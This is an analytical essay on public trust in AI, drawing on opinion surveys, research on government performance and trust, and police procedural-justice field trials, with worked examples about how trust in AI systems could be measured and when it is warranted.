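Even good measures of opinion can move in different directions, as Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University shows. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who say AI does worse than people fell seven points for driving and five for medical advice. Most of the shift was toward rating AI as about equal to people. Yet from 2025 to 2026, the share who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, and the share who trust businesses to use it responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

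Gallup's data don't show that Americans lost trust in AI as they came to think better of its abilities. Between 2023 and 2026, opinion of AI's abilities improved, the share of people who saw more harm than good hardly changed from 40%, and trust in businesses rose a little. Gallup compared abilities only between those two years, so the data don't show how opinion of them moved during the final year, when attitudes worsened.

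The trust item in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) reads, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" This question is about companies' intentions, not the technology's reliability. A teenager who believes that cars can drive themselves safely might still expect the manufacturer to sell the location data.

People can also use AI more without trusting it more. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. The share who had used a major AI tool had risen from 50% in November 2024 to 72%. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46%, although Democrats and Republicans had moved in opposite directions. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority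 for a medical procedure. For each of these decisions, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement.

The 72% includes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so it would have risen even if everyone had come away disappointed. People who use AI for emails but oppose it for parole decisions may set a higher bar when the stakes are higher. The respondents were volunteers, recruited to match the population on age, gender and other traits. Careless answers in such a sample would inflate a share as small as the one in ten who would let AI decide alone, so real support may be even lower. The survey does not show how many people would let a single human official decide alone.

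### Opinion across countries

Americans' pessimism about AI is not typical of other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 59% of respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, up from 55% a year earlier. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. Many people evidently hold both views, and a single scale from "for" to "against" would place them in the middle with people who have no view. Comparisons between countries need care, because online samples in some poorer countries overrepresent educated city-dwellers.

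The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on public trust in governments' use of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked people in 2025 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. On average, 43% were confident of better-tailored services and 42% of lower costs. Fewer were confident of human oversight (37%), fair treatment (35%), openness about AI use (34%) and data protection (32%).

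The OECD calls 35% of people "very skeptical" because they weren't confident of any of the six items, but it counts only answers from 6 to 10 on a 0-to-10 scale as confident. Someone who ticked 5 every time, perhaps for lack of information, is therefore grouped with someone who ticked 0. On tailored services, 43% were confident, 25% were neutral or answered "don't know", and roughly a third actively lacked confidence. The question was also about the future, so people were making forecasts rather than judging a record.

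People who trust their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI. Yet high-trust countries were not reliably more optimistic than low-trust ones. Invented figures show how both can be true:

| | High-trust country | Low-trust country |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust the government | 70% | 30% |
| Optimists about AI among them | 40% | 60% |
| Optimists among everyone else | 10% | 30% |
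| Optimists overall | 31% | 39% |

In each country, optimism about AI is 30 points higher among people who trust the government, but the low-trust country is more optimistic overall. Other factors must determine the national level, and the OECD suggests experience of digital services and cultural attitudes to technology. Raising trust in government may therefore not make a country more optimistic about AI. The link between trust and optimism also doesn't suggest that the optimism is warranted, since people who feel general goodwill towards AI may not notice if a particular system gets worse.

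### Healthcare

Pew came closer to asking about specific tasks in its report on medicine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 78% would accept AI translating for a patient, including 26% who would accept it without human review. Only 5% would accept AI deciding insurance claims on its own, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions.

When Pew asked about AI in diagnosis and treatment, 37% of adults expected it to lead to better health and 36% to worse, but 60% were uncomfortable with its use in their own care and 30% were comfortable. Even if everyone who expected worse health was uncomfortable, at least 24% of adults were uncomfortable without expecting worse health. About half of Americans think AI would harm the relationship between patient and doctor, and about half fear for the security of their records. A hospital that responded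 with better accuracy figures would therefore miss many people's reasons for discomfort.

The even split on health outcomes has hardly changed since 2022, but younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 who expect worse health rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of those 65 and older who expect better health rose by eight points to 42%.

Pew released these findings on October 29, a week after Microsoft's diagnosis study appeared, but the interviews took place in June. The findings therefore can't reflect public reaction to that study.

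### Trust in named brands

For a buyer choosing between products, trust in a particular maker is more useful than trust in "AI". Morning Consult asks people whether they trust each brand "to do the right thing". The table uses Laughlin's figures for March and April 2026, counting "a lot" and "some" as trust, and "not much" and "not at all" as distrust. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

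| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust minus distrust | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | 72% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | 58% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | 65% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | 56% |

Meta AI ties for first place among the four brands by the share of Americans who trust it. It ties for last when distrust is subtracted from trust, and it ranks last outright among people with an opinion. Anthropic rises on these two measures because nearly three-quarters of Americans have no view of it, which keeps its overall share of trust low. More Americans trust than distrust each of the four brands, even though the same pollster found that 63% trust AI only a little or not at all.

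Trust rankings also differ with experience of the products. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 volunteers who use AI assistants. Among people who ranked both assistants in each pair, 59% put Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who knew of it and hadn't used it. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, concludes that Claude earns trust through use. That may be true, but people who already trusted Claude were also more likely to start using it, and a single survey can't separate the effect of use on trust from the effect of trust on use.

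None of these figures shows whether the most trusted brand is the most accurate, since neither Morning Consult nor Zou tested the products. Studies that compare trust in AI brands with measured accuracy seem to be rare, if any exist. Such a study would have to give the brands' current models the same tasks, ask people how much they would rely on each brand for those tasks, and finish before the next versions came out. Asking whether a brand will "do the right thing" wouldn't be specific enough.

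### A checklist of misreadings

Before reporting a survey result as evidence of trust, an evaluator can look for these signs in the data.

| Misreading | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Taking an effect of wording for a change of mind | The shift appears between two pollsters but not within either one's own series |
| Taking worry for doubt about reliability | The most worried people rate AI's performance as highly as everyone else does |
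| Counting the undecided as opponents | The majority disappears when "neutral" and "don't know" get their own column |
| Taking careless answers for a real minority | The group shrinks sharply after the pollster removes people who failed an attention check |
| Taking use for trust | Use rises equally among people who trust AI and people who don't |
| Comparing trends that start in different years | The contrast weakens or reverses when both trends start in the same year |
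| Applying a pattern among individuals to whole countries | A plot of country averages shows no slope, or the opposite one |

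## Does better performance raise trust? Evidence from governments and public services

A company that expects to win public trust by making its AI system more accurate is relying on the *performance hypothesis*, the claim that institutions gain public trust by delivering better results. Governments relied on it long before AI companies did. Many reformed their public services partly to win back distrustful citizens, so researchers have had decades to study whether this works. They have fairly good evidence that worse results reduce trust in a government, but much weaker evidence that better results increase it.

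### Comparing countries

After communism collapsed, Eastern Europeans had to decide whether to trust parliaments and courts that were only a few years old. Some researchers expected trust to depend on culture, meaning what people had learned as children and how far they trusted each other. Others expected it to depend on how well the new institutions performed. *What Are the Origins of Political Trust?* (Mishler and Rose, 2001) tested both theories in ten post-communist countries and found strong support for the performance theory and little for the cultural one. People's own assessments of how their country was doing mattered most.

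Those assessments may be wrong, so a stricter test compares trust with independent measures of performance. *Political Trust as the Evaluation of Process and Performance* (Van der Meer and Hakhverdian, 2017) made this comparison for 42 European countries, using a 2008 survey and six economic indicators, including growth, inflation and unemployment. Some indicators seemed to affect trust until the analysis accounted for corruption. After that, none had the expected relationship with trust, while people in more corrupt countries clearly trusted their institutions less.

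This is weaker evidence against the performance hypothesis than it looks. Rich countries tend to be less corrupt than poor ones, and 42 countries are too few to separate the two influences cleanly. Most of the interviews also took place before the financial crisis hit Europe in the autumn of 2008, and people may pay less attention to the economy in calmer times.

The study also found that corruption was much more strongly linked to lower trust among educated people. On a scale from 0 to 6, the predicted trust of the most educated fell from 3.4 in the cleanest countries to 1.5 in the most corrupt. Among the least educated, it fell only from 2.4 to 2.3. Either educated people know more about corruption or they mind it more, but the survey data don't show which.

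Information seems to matter for whole countries too. *Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022) compares average trust in government with experts' ratings of how well each country is governed, and splits the countries by how free their media and public debate are. The table gives the correlation between trust and each rating, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship, and a negative number means trust is higher where the rating is lower.

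| Expert rating | 43 open societies | 35 closed societies |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Control of corruption | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Rule of law | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Liberal democracy | 0.37 | −0.64 |

In open societies, government effectiveness accounts for about a third of the variation in trust (the correlation is 0.59, which squared is 0.35). In closed societies it accounts for almost none, and people express more trust the less democratic their country is.

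People in closed societies seem to want the same things from government as people in open ones. In ten closed societies, the belief that parliament is competent predicted trust in it better than the belief that it is impartial or free of corruption. Norris suggests that propaganda misleads many people about how competent their leaders are, that others hide their distrust from interviewers, and that some may sincerely prefer a strong leader. Norris divided the countries only roughly, at the average score for free expression, so the closed group includes Brazil and Mexico, which hold competitive elections and have very low trust.

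### The causality problem

Even a strong correlation between performance and trust wouldn't show that performance causes trust. Van de Walle and Bouckaert (2003), in *Public service performance and trust in government*, accept that performance has some effect on trust, but point out that people who already trust the government may also rate its services more highly.

This can be misleading. Suppose a town's buses are equally punctual for everybody, but the half of its 1,000 residents who trust the council rate the buses more generously in a poll.

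| | Rate the buses good | Rate the buses poor |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the council | 400 | 100 |
| Don't trust the council | 200 | 300 |

In this town, 67% of the 600 residents who rate the buses good trust the council, compared with 25% of the 400 who rate them poor. Every passenger had the same service, and the council could double the number of buses without gaining any trust. An analyst who assumed that opinions of the buses drive trust would wrongly tell the council that satisfying a passenger raises trust by 42 points.

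Comparing trust with punctuality records instead of ratings avoids this error, but trust can also improve performance. A government that people trust has more freedom to try new things, and its citizens are more likely to cooperate. Some of the correlation Norris found may therefore exist because trust improves government.

In the OECD's *Survey on Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2024), which covers 30 countries, people satisfied with administrative services, such as applying for a passport, were 4.7 percentage points more likely to trust the civil service than otherwise similar people who were not. The OECD warns that causation may run either way here too. Even if satisfaction caused the whole difference, satisfying everyone would raise trust by only about 1.6 points (a third of 4.7), because about two-thirds of people are already satisfied.

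In a Hong Kong survey, Xiao, Gong and Tu (2024), in *Why Trust Weighs More?*, found that trust in government institutions influenced perceptions of their effectiveness more than those perceptions influenced trust. They conclude that trust depends partly on an institution's perceived character, and that this kind of trust lasts longer than trust based on results. Their finding is about perceived effectiveness, so it doesn't show that people would keep trusting an institution whose work became visibly worse.

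*A Meta-Analysis of the Government Performance-Trust Link* (Zhang, Li and Yang, 2022) pooled more than 70 studies because researchers disagreed about how culture and research methods affect the link. But averaging the results doesn't separate the two directions of causation if most of the studies mix them up.

Interviewing the same people several times helps more, since it can show which attitude changed first. In these interviews, people who become dissatisfied with the welfare state seem to lose trust in politics, and that loss of trust then seems to make them more pessimistic about the welfare state.

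### The Great Recession

A cleaner test needs a change in performance that trust did not cause. A *natural experiment*, a real event that changes one factor for some people and not others, can provide one. *The Great Recession, Government Performance, and Citizen Trust* (Yunsoo Lee, 2018) uses the economic crisis that began around 2008, because it hit some euro countries much harder than others.

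The method, *difference-in-differences*, takes the change in trust in the countries the crisis hit hard and subtracts the change in similar countries over the same years. This removes anything that affected all the countries equally and leaves the effect of the crisis, if trust would otherwise have moved in parallel in the two groups. The table uses Lee's figures, with trust on a scale from 0 to 10. The "after" survey dates from 2012 and the "before" survey from 2006, except in Greece and Italy, where Lee had to use 2004.

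| Country | Change in unemployment rate, 2006–2012 (points) | Trust before | Trust after | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +15.4 | 4.70 | 2.66 | −2.04 |
| Italy | +3.9 | 4.50 | 3.55 | −0.95 |
| Spain | +16.3 | 4.61 | 4.07 | −0.53 |
| Portugal | +7.9 | 3.64 | 3.12 | −0.52 |
| Belgium | −0.7 | 4.91 | 4.62 | −0.29 |
| France | +0.9 | 4.29 | 4.20 | −0.10 |
| Germany | −4.9 | 4.51 | 4.62 | +0.11 |
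| Netherlands | +1.9 | 5.46 | 5.60 | +0.15 |

Trust fell by an average of 1.01 points in the four southern countries and 0.03 points in the other four, so the estimated effect is a loss of about 0.98 points. That is a large drop on this scale, but the estimate shrinks to about 0.64 points without Greece.

Lee concludes that performance affects trust. The direction of the result is convincing, but it is less clear which aspect of performance mattered. Unemployment rose slightly more in Spain than in Greece, but Greeks lost almost four times as much trust. Italians also lost more trust than Spaniards, although unemployment rose only a quarter as much in Italy. Spending cuts, political unrest or the way each government handled the crisis may explain these differences, and Lee acknowledges that unrest could have contributed to the fall in trust. Low-income people depended more on the services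 and jobs that disappeared, and they lost more trust than people on higher incomes, which fits the idea that people respond to what happens to them.

Even if the recession caused the whole fall in trust, the government may not have deserved all of it. A government can regulate its banks badly or make the wrong cuts, but it can also be unlucky, as when its trading partners' economies shrink. Citizens who blame it for bad luck are reacting to results that reveal little about its competence. An AI forecasting tool could similarly lose trust after an earthquake that no forecaster could have predicted.

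The study also can't show that good results raise trust, because the main event it covers was a disaster. The closest case to a success in the table is Germany, where unemployment fell by almost half and trust rose by 0.11 points.

### When a service closes

Family doctors' (GP) practices and schools close in some neighbourhoods and stay open in others, which gives researchers many small natural experiments. *Public Service Delivery and Support for the Populist Right*, by Dickson, Hobolt and colleagues, studies GP practices in England, where nearly 1,700, about a quarter of the total, have closed since 2013. Most patients enter the National Health Service (NHS) through their GP.

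When a practice closes, its patients have to register elsewhere, so the researchers looked at neighbouring practices that took them in. Over the next five years, the share of patients there who rated their overall experience "very good" fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points compared with practices that had no closure nearby. Before the closures, ratings in the two groups had moved in parallel, as the method requires.

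The researchers then followed the political views of people living near a closure. Support for populist right parties rose by about 1 point in a large household survey and by 2 to 4 points in a smaller election survey with less precise locations. The closures had almost no effect on people's willingness to vote Labour, the opposition party with the closest ties to the NHS. If voters had only wanted better healthcare, some would probably have moved to Labour, so voters may have lost faith in established parties more generally.

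This evidence is only a hint about trust, because the researchers measured votes. Stroppe (2023) argues in *Left behind in a public services wasteland?* that research on voting doesn't directly show what people's attitudes are. The same limit applies to two similar natural experiments. Niels Nyholt studied 315 school closures and 30 hospital closures in Denmark and found that mayors lost about 1.6 points of support. Cremaschi and colleagues studied an Italian reform that used an arbitrary cut-off to force some small municipalities to share services with their neighbours, while others of similar size kept their own. The reform reduced access to services, and support for radical-right parties rose among the voters it affected.

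Some effects of closures also fade. *Access to Healthcare and Voting* followed more than 10 million rural Americans and found that those whose nearest hospital had closed were less likely to vote in the next election. But their turnout returned to about its earlier level within 12 months. A researcher who interviewed people only once, two years after a closure, might have missed the effect.

Evidence on new or better services is harder to find. Dickson and colleagues note that research on whether incumbents gain votes by expanding services comes mostly from poorer countries and has mixed results. Opening a surgery may not raise trust as much as closing one lowers it.

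### Experience and official statistics

Using a public service and reading about its performance can affect trust very differently. A patient who waits three weeks for an appointment has experienced the delay directly, while one who reads that the average wait has fallen to four days has to decide whether to believe it.

In February 2024, Andrea Leadsom, the British minister responsible for GP services, claimed that practice closures did not affect the quality of care. Patients at neighbouring practices had by then been giving lower ratings for years, and their own difficulty in making an appointment was likely to influence them more than a minister's statement.

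*Trust in Governmental Institutions* (Hansen, 2021) argues that researchers have focused too much on outcomes such as the unemployment rate, which citizens often don't know accurately. Even when people know the figures, their biases affect how they interpret them. Hansen expects direct encounters with teachers, nurses and police officers to matter more than researchers have assumed. Some of the effect of these encounters comes from how people are treated, as well as from the result they get. The best-known evidence on the effect of treatment comes from police experiments.

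In *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, Meng and Li combined 461 results from 75 studies and found that, on average, information about public sector performance improved people's attitudes and their view of that performance. The effect tended to be stronger when a third party supplied the information, and when the figures were absolute ("92 trains in 100 arrived on time") rather than comparative.

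A short calculation shows why the source matters so much. Suppose two residents both think there is a 50% chance that the tax office's chatbot is accurate. They agree that the tax office would publish good figures if the chatbot were accurate. If it were not, they think the office would publish good figures anyway with probability d. After seeing good figures, each should believe that the chatbot is accurate with probability

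0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × d) = 1 / (1 + d).

A resident who trusts the tax office might put d at 0.1, and should now be 91% confident in the chatbot. A resident who distrusts it might put d at 0.9, and should be only 53% confident. Both have reasoned correctly from the same figures, but the first resident's confidence has risen 41 points and the second's only 3. Official statistics therefore raise confidence most among people who already trust the publisher. An independent source can persuade the others, but only if they believe it would have reported bad figures too.

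An AI developer's benchmark results resemble official statistics in this way. Personal experience doesn't have this weakness, but it is too small a sample to reveal rare failures, so the public still has to rely on figures reported by others for those.

Even a vivid account of someone else's experience may do little to change trust. *Public Service Experiences* (Gillissen, Goubin and de Blok, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,331 people in eight European countries. The treatment groups read comments, presented as coming from local residents, about a council moving its services online. The comments described good or bad results and a good or bad process. The table shows how each version changed answers on five-point scales, compared with a group that read no comments.

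| Version of the comments | Opinion of the service | Trust in the council |
|---|---|---|
| Good result, good process | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Good result, bad process | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| Bad result, good process | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Bad result, bad process | −0.70 | −0.15 |

Only the last version clearly changed trust, and it changed trust much less than it changed people's opinion of the service. Two short comments from strangers give people little experience of a service, so years of good service might well change trust more. Still, a council that measured only satisfaction would have overestimated the effect on trust.

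### Visibility

Van de Walle and Bouckaert argue that performance affects trust only under "very specific conditions". The evidence from public services suggests four such conditions: people have to see the results, credit them to the right body, compare them with what they expected, and agree on what counts as good. With AI systems, one or more of these conditions is often missing.

Closures are useful to researchers partly because they are easy to see. Successes are often invisible, particularly when success means preventing something bad. Suppose a bank's AI system stops 9,900 of 10,000 attempted thefts. The 100 customers who lost money find it missing, but the other 9,900 never learn that the system protected them unless the bank tells them. If a better version stops 9,950, the only visible improvement is that 50 fewer people complain.

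If the bank sent customers a message each time the system blocked a payment, they would judge the system by the number of messages, and blocking legitimate payments would raise that number. To make the successes visible without rewarding false alarms, the bank would need an independent auditor to check a random sample of blocked payments and publish how many were thefts.

In Norris's closed societies, where institutions control what the public learns about them, citizens seem to value competence as much as anyone, but their trust doesn't follow experts' ratings of it. A user who knows an AI system only from its maker's advertising has the same difficulty judging competence.

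### Attribution

Voters often can't tell which politician is responsible for what. Writing for the London School of Economics in 2023, Nyholt argues that school and hospital closures are an exception because they connect people's daily lives to a decision by a particular elected body. Without that connection, voters may blame someone else. In England, GP closures raised support for the populist right more in areas with more immigration, and Dickson and colleagues suggest that immigrants are easy to blame when services decline.

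People can also credit the wrong party for good performance. If a doctor uses an AI system to catch a rare disease, the patient will probably thank the doctor, and the system will gain no trust however often this happens. More seriously, the patient will trust the doctor for a skill that depends on both the doctor and the system. If the hospital cancels its subscription to the system, diagnoses will get worse, but the patient's trust will stay the same, at least until somebody notices the errors. By the causal test of warrant, the part of the patient's trust in the doctor that was earned by the system's contribution is unwarranted.

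An AI system may also get credit for work done by people. If employees correct a chatbot's worst answers before customers see them, customers will trust the chatbot more than they should, and the company may be tempted to lay off the employees. In both cases the remedy is to tell people who or what did each part of the job, and to measure reliability with and without human help.

### Expectations

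Whether a result impresses people depends on what they compare it with. Dickson and colleagues expect a decline in services to do particular damage in Western Europe because people there are used to good ones. Van der Meer and Hakhverdian point out that researchers who compare countries assume citizens judge their government against other countries, while researchers who compare years assume citizens judge it against the past. Few people have the figures for both comparisons, and they may make neither.

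Rural American turnout returned to its earlier level within a year, perhaps because people got used to losing a hospital or found another one. If people also get used to improvements, better performance would raise trust for a while, until they came to expect it as the minimum.

This matters more for AI than for buses because AI systems change so quickly. Suppose a translation system improves from 90% to 95% of sentences correct in a year, while advertising leads its users to expect 99%. They may end the year more disappointed, even though the system makes half as many errors. A developer can avoid some of this by stating the expected error rate for each task before release. The goal is accurate expectations rather than low ones. A company that promised 80% and delivered 95% might please its customers, but it would have led them to expect too little.

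### Agreed standards

Almost everyone in Britain wants a health service that treats patients promptly and well, so voters of every party are disappointed when it gets worse. Political scientists call this a *valence issue*, an issue where people share a goal and disagree only about who can achieve it. On other issues, the same result pleases some people and angers others.

The evidence for this condition is mixed. If people judged governments by their own priorities, unemployment would damage trust more on the left and inflation more on the right. Van der Meer and Hakhverdian found no such differences that supported the theory. But the economy had little effect on trust in their data, so there was little for political values to strengthen or weaken.

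For AI, the condition separates tasks with an agreed right answer from tasks without one. Most people would accept that a translation system has improved if it makes fewer mistakes. A system that recommends which prisoners to release is different, because some people care most about preventing crimes and others about not detaining harmless people. The developer could reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, call the result an improvement, and lose the trust of people who care more about the errors that increased. More accuracy figures won't settle a disagreement about which errors matter most, so the agency that uses the system has to decide this openly before anyone can measure whether the system performs well.

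### Testing whether an upgrade raised trust

An organisation that improves an AI system can create a natural experiment by releasing the new version in some places first. Suppose a tax office gives a more accurate chatbot to half its regions, chosen at random, and surveys 1,000 people in each half before the release and another 1,000 in each six months later.

| | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
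|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with the new version | 48% | 55% | +7 |
| Regions with the old version | 47% | 52% | +5 |

The effect of the upgrade is 7 − 5 = 2 points. If the tax office had released the new version everywhere and compared trust before and after, it would have attributed all 7 points to the upgrade.

Even the 2 points could be due to chance. With four separate samples of n people and trust near 50%, the margin of error on the result is about 1.96/√n, or 6 points for samples of 1,000. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 9,600 people per sample, or fewer if the same people were interviewed twice. The effects of GP closures on voting were about this small, so an ordinary opinion poll will usually miss the effect of a single improvement.

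The tax office should also ask people about something that did not change, such as its telephone line. If ratings of the telephone line rise in the upgraded regions but not in the others, the tax office has probably measured general goodwill and not the effect of a more accurate chatbot. It should check that trust in the two groups moved in parallel before the release, and count the chatbot's errors afterwards. If trust rose in the upgraded regions but the error rate there stayed the same, people may trust the new version more simply because it looks better.

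## Does fair procedure raise trust, and is that trust warranted?

Most people can't tell whether a tax office has become more accurate, but anyone who phones it can tell whether the person who answered listened. The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people judge the police, courts and other authorities more by how those authorities treat them than by the outcomes they receive. He calls good treatment *procedural justice*. It includes the same things as procedural fairness, and researchers usually add signs that the authority means well.

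In Tyler's theory, when an authority treats people fairly, they come to see it as *legitimate*, meaning entitled to be obeyed. People who see the police this way then cooperate with them and obey the law. Researchers often measure legitimacy and trust with overlapping questions, though the two aren't quite the same.

### The theory and the objection to it

Some of the early evidence came from civil courts. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to reduce the load on its courts by sending small car-accident claims to quick, non-binding arbitration hearings. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reports that private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, because people who would have settled now wanted a hearing. They rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money. In a later study of federal arbitration, whether people accepted an award was more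 strongly associated with how fair they found the procedure (coefficient 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, found a similar pattern in interviews with 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or courts. Sunshine and Tyler (2003), in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, later found in two surveys of New Yorkers that fair procedure mattered more to police legitimacy than the risk of getting caught, success against crime, or an even distribution of police services.

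These surveys have the same weakness as the bus ratings in the town that trusts its council, because someone who already trusts the police may remember an ordinary traffic stop as a polite one. Sunshine and Tyler accepted that trust might lead people to see the police as fair, rather than the reverse, and called for experiments. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that nobody had shown that fair treatment makes people obey the law. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they add that a shortage of experiments is not the only problem. People's ideas of fairness and legitimacy, they argue, build up over a lifetime from history, family and community, so a few encounters with officers may do little to change them.

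Police conduct may also differ from what citizens report. Worden and McLean (2017), in *Citizens’ Subjective Experience and Police Action*, compared citizens' judgments of their police encounters to trained observers' accounts of them. Fair conduct improved citizens' judgments only very slightly, and unfair conduct worsened them somewhat more. Citizens also rated the police more generously than the observers' accounts seemed to justify.

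### Five field trials

The first large field experiment took place at roadblocks in Queensland, Australia, where police stop drivers at random for breath tests. A standard stop took about 20 seconds. At 30 of 60 roadblocks, chosen at random, officers also explained that the stop was random, said why drink-driving worried them, asked for the driver's views and said thank you. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports that drivers at these roadblocks were more satisfied than drivers at the ordinary ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. A difference of that size would put about 57% of them above the median driver at an ordinary roadblock. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues) also reports a gain in legitimacy from the same trial.

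The Queensland results have two weaknesses. First, only 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire. Second, 17.4% of drivers in the experimental group said the stop had changed their view of the police, compared with 12.5% of the others, but the question did not ask whether the view had changed for better or worse, according to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*.

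*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) describes an attempt to repeat this success in Scotland. The researchers divided 20 road policing units into matched pairs, and one unit in each pair gave drivers a set of key messages and a leaflet. Ratings of fairness and satisfaction improved in the comparison areas but not where officers used the messages. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, and only 6.6% of drivers replied. General trust and legitimacy did not change significantly. All seven measures changed less favourably where officers used the messages than in the comparison areas, but the same drivers supplied all seven, so they aren't seven separate pieces of evidence.

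In *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy*, Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand (2019) recruited 2,013 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, for what looked like an unrelated survey, then assigned half of their households to a police visit. Officers had a friendly ten-minute talk with residents, told them that nobody was in trouble, and left a card with a work phone number. Three days later, attitudes to the police were about 7 points higher on a 100-point scale among the people the officers reached. The gain was about 11 points for Black residents and 6 for white residents, and it was largest among people who had started out most hostile. An improvement remained after 21 days, when the surveys ended. Officers reached only 412 of the 1,007 people on their list, so the average gain after three days was roughly 3 points across everyone they tried to visit.

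A much larger project produced no such gain. Graeme Blair, Jeremy Weinstein and colleagues ran coordinated trials of community policing, mainly town meetings and foot patrols, in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. The programmes reached nine million people in 516 areas, and researchers interviewed 18,382 citizens, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2021). In *The Effects of Community Policing on Trust in Police and Crime*, Kuipers reports no overall gain in trust and no fall in crime, whether the programme lasted 6 or 17 months.

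*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial on 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half the streets got officers with 40 hours of training in fair treatment. Observers who didn't know which officers had the training rode along on 129 shifts and recorded fairer conduct and much less disrespect from the trained officers. Those officers made over 60% fewer arrests, and their streets had 14% fewer recorded crimes during the trial than the comparison streets. Residents there became less likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force, but their ratings of police legitimacy barely changed.

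### Why the results differ

For a fairness programme to raise trust in the police, officers have to change their behaviour, and people have to notice the change and extend their opinion of a few officers to the whole force. Different trials failed at different steps.

| Trial | Did officers behave differently? | Did people see fairer treatment? | Did trust or legitimacy rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
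| Scotland | Only partly as planned | Less than in comparison areas | No |
| New Haven | Yes, for one visit | Not reported separately | Yes, for at least 21 days |
| Six countries | Somewhat, but not in Brazil | No overall gain | No |
| Three US cities | Yes | Less harassment, but no gain in overall fairness | No |

Training can change officers' behaviour. *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales, 2025) reports a trial with 1,854 Mexico City officers in which training improved every measure of procedural justice. But Scottish officers had less to change, because many already explained the stop and reassured the driver, whereas ordinary stops in Queensland were almost wordless. On every question about the encounter, at least 80% of Scottish drivers' answers were positive.

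The Scottish officers also had grievances of their own after a recent merger of eight regional forces into one. The researchers later interviewed the units and reported in *Where did it all go wrong?* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2016) that many officers had misunderstood the experiment and some had not complied with parts of it. The leaflet was probably not to blame, since the 20 drivers who didn't remember getting one were even less satisfied than the rest. *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a thesis that draws on the Scottish trial and five other experiments, finds that an encounter with the police does have its effect through perceived fairness. If that's right, the Scottish programme failed because it didn't make drivers feel more fairly treated, and we can learn little from its failure about what happens when drivers do feel that way.

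In the six-country project, officers often listened but could not act. Citizens raised domestic abuse, harassment and fraud, while senior police wanted officers to work on major crimes. Frequent transfers also removed officers before residents got to know them. People have little reason to change their minds about the police if nothing happens after they speak at a town meeting.

The trials also differed in whom they surveyed. Queensland drivers had just met the officer they were rating. The surveys in the three American cities covered residents of a street, many of whom may never have spoken to a trained officer. Other officers also still did about half of the policing there.

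*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a review that pooled 40 evaluations of police programmes. The odds that people felt satisfied or confident were 1.75 times as high with the programme as without it. The odds ratio for legitimacy was 1.58, but this estimate came from only seven evaluations and was too imprecise to rule out no effect. An effect of that size would still be worthwhile, since it would raise a starting level of 50% to 61%, so the evidence on legitimacy is better described as thin than as negative.

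### What a polite officer is evidence of

Police in the three American cities became more trustworthy but gained no legitimacy, while police in New Haven gained a good deal of it through visits in which they talked with residents for ten minutes. One of the largest immediate effects was on residents' belief that the police do their job well, although the visits contained almost no information about how well the police solve crimes. The visits would have gone the same way if the department's detectives had been twice as good or half as good, so by the causal test of warrant, this part of the gain was unwarranted.

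Other parts may have been warranted. Residents learned that at least one officer was courteous and willing to take their calls, which is some evidence that the police would treat them decently next time. How well fair treatment supports trust depends on what people trust the police to do. It is direct evidence that the police will be respectful, but much weaker evidence that they will find a stolen car. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* also points out that principles of fair treatment don't settle when the police should use their power at all. For example, an officer can be courteous while making an unjustified stop.

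New Haven residents also became slightly less supportive of body cameras after the visits, though the effect had faded by day 21. If it had lasted, the visits would have raised trust in the police while weakening support for one way of checking on them.

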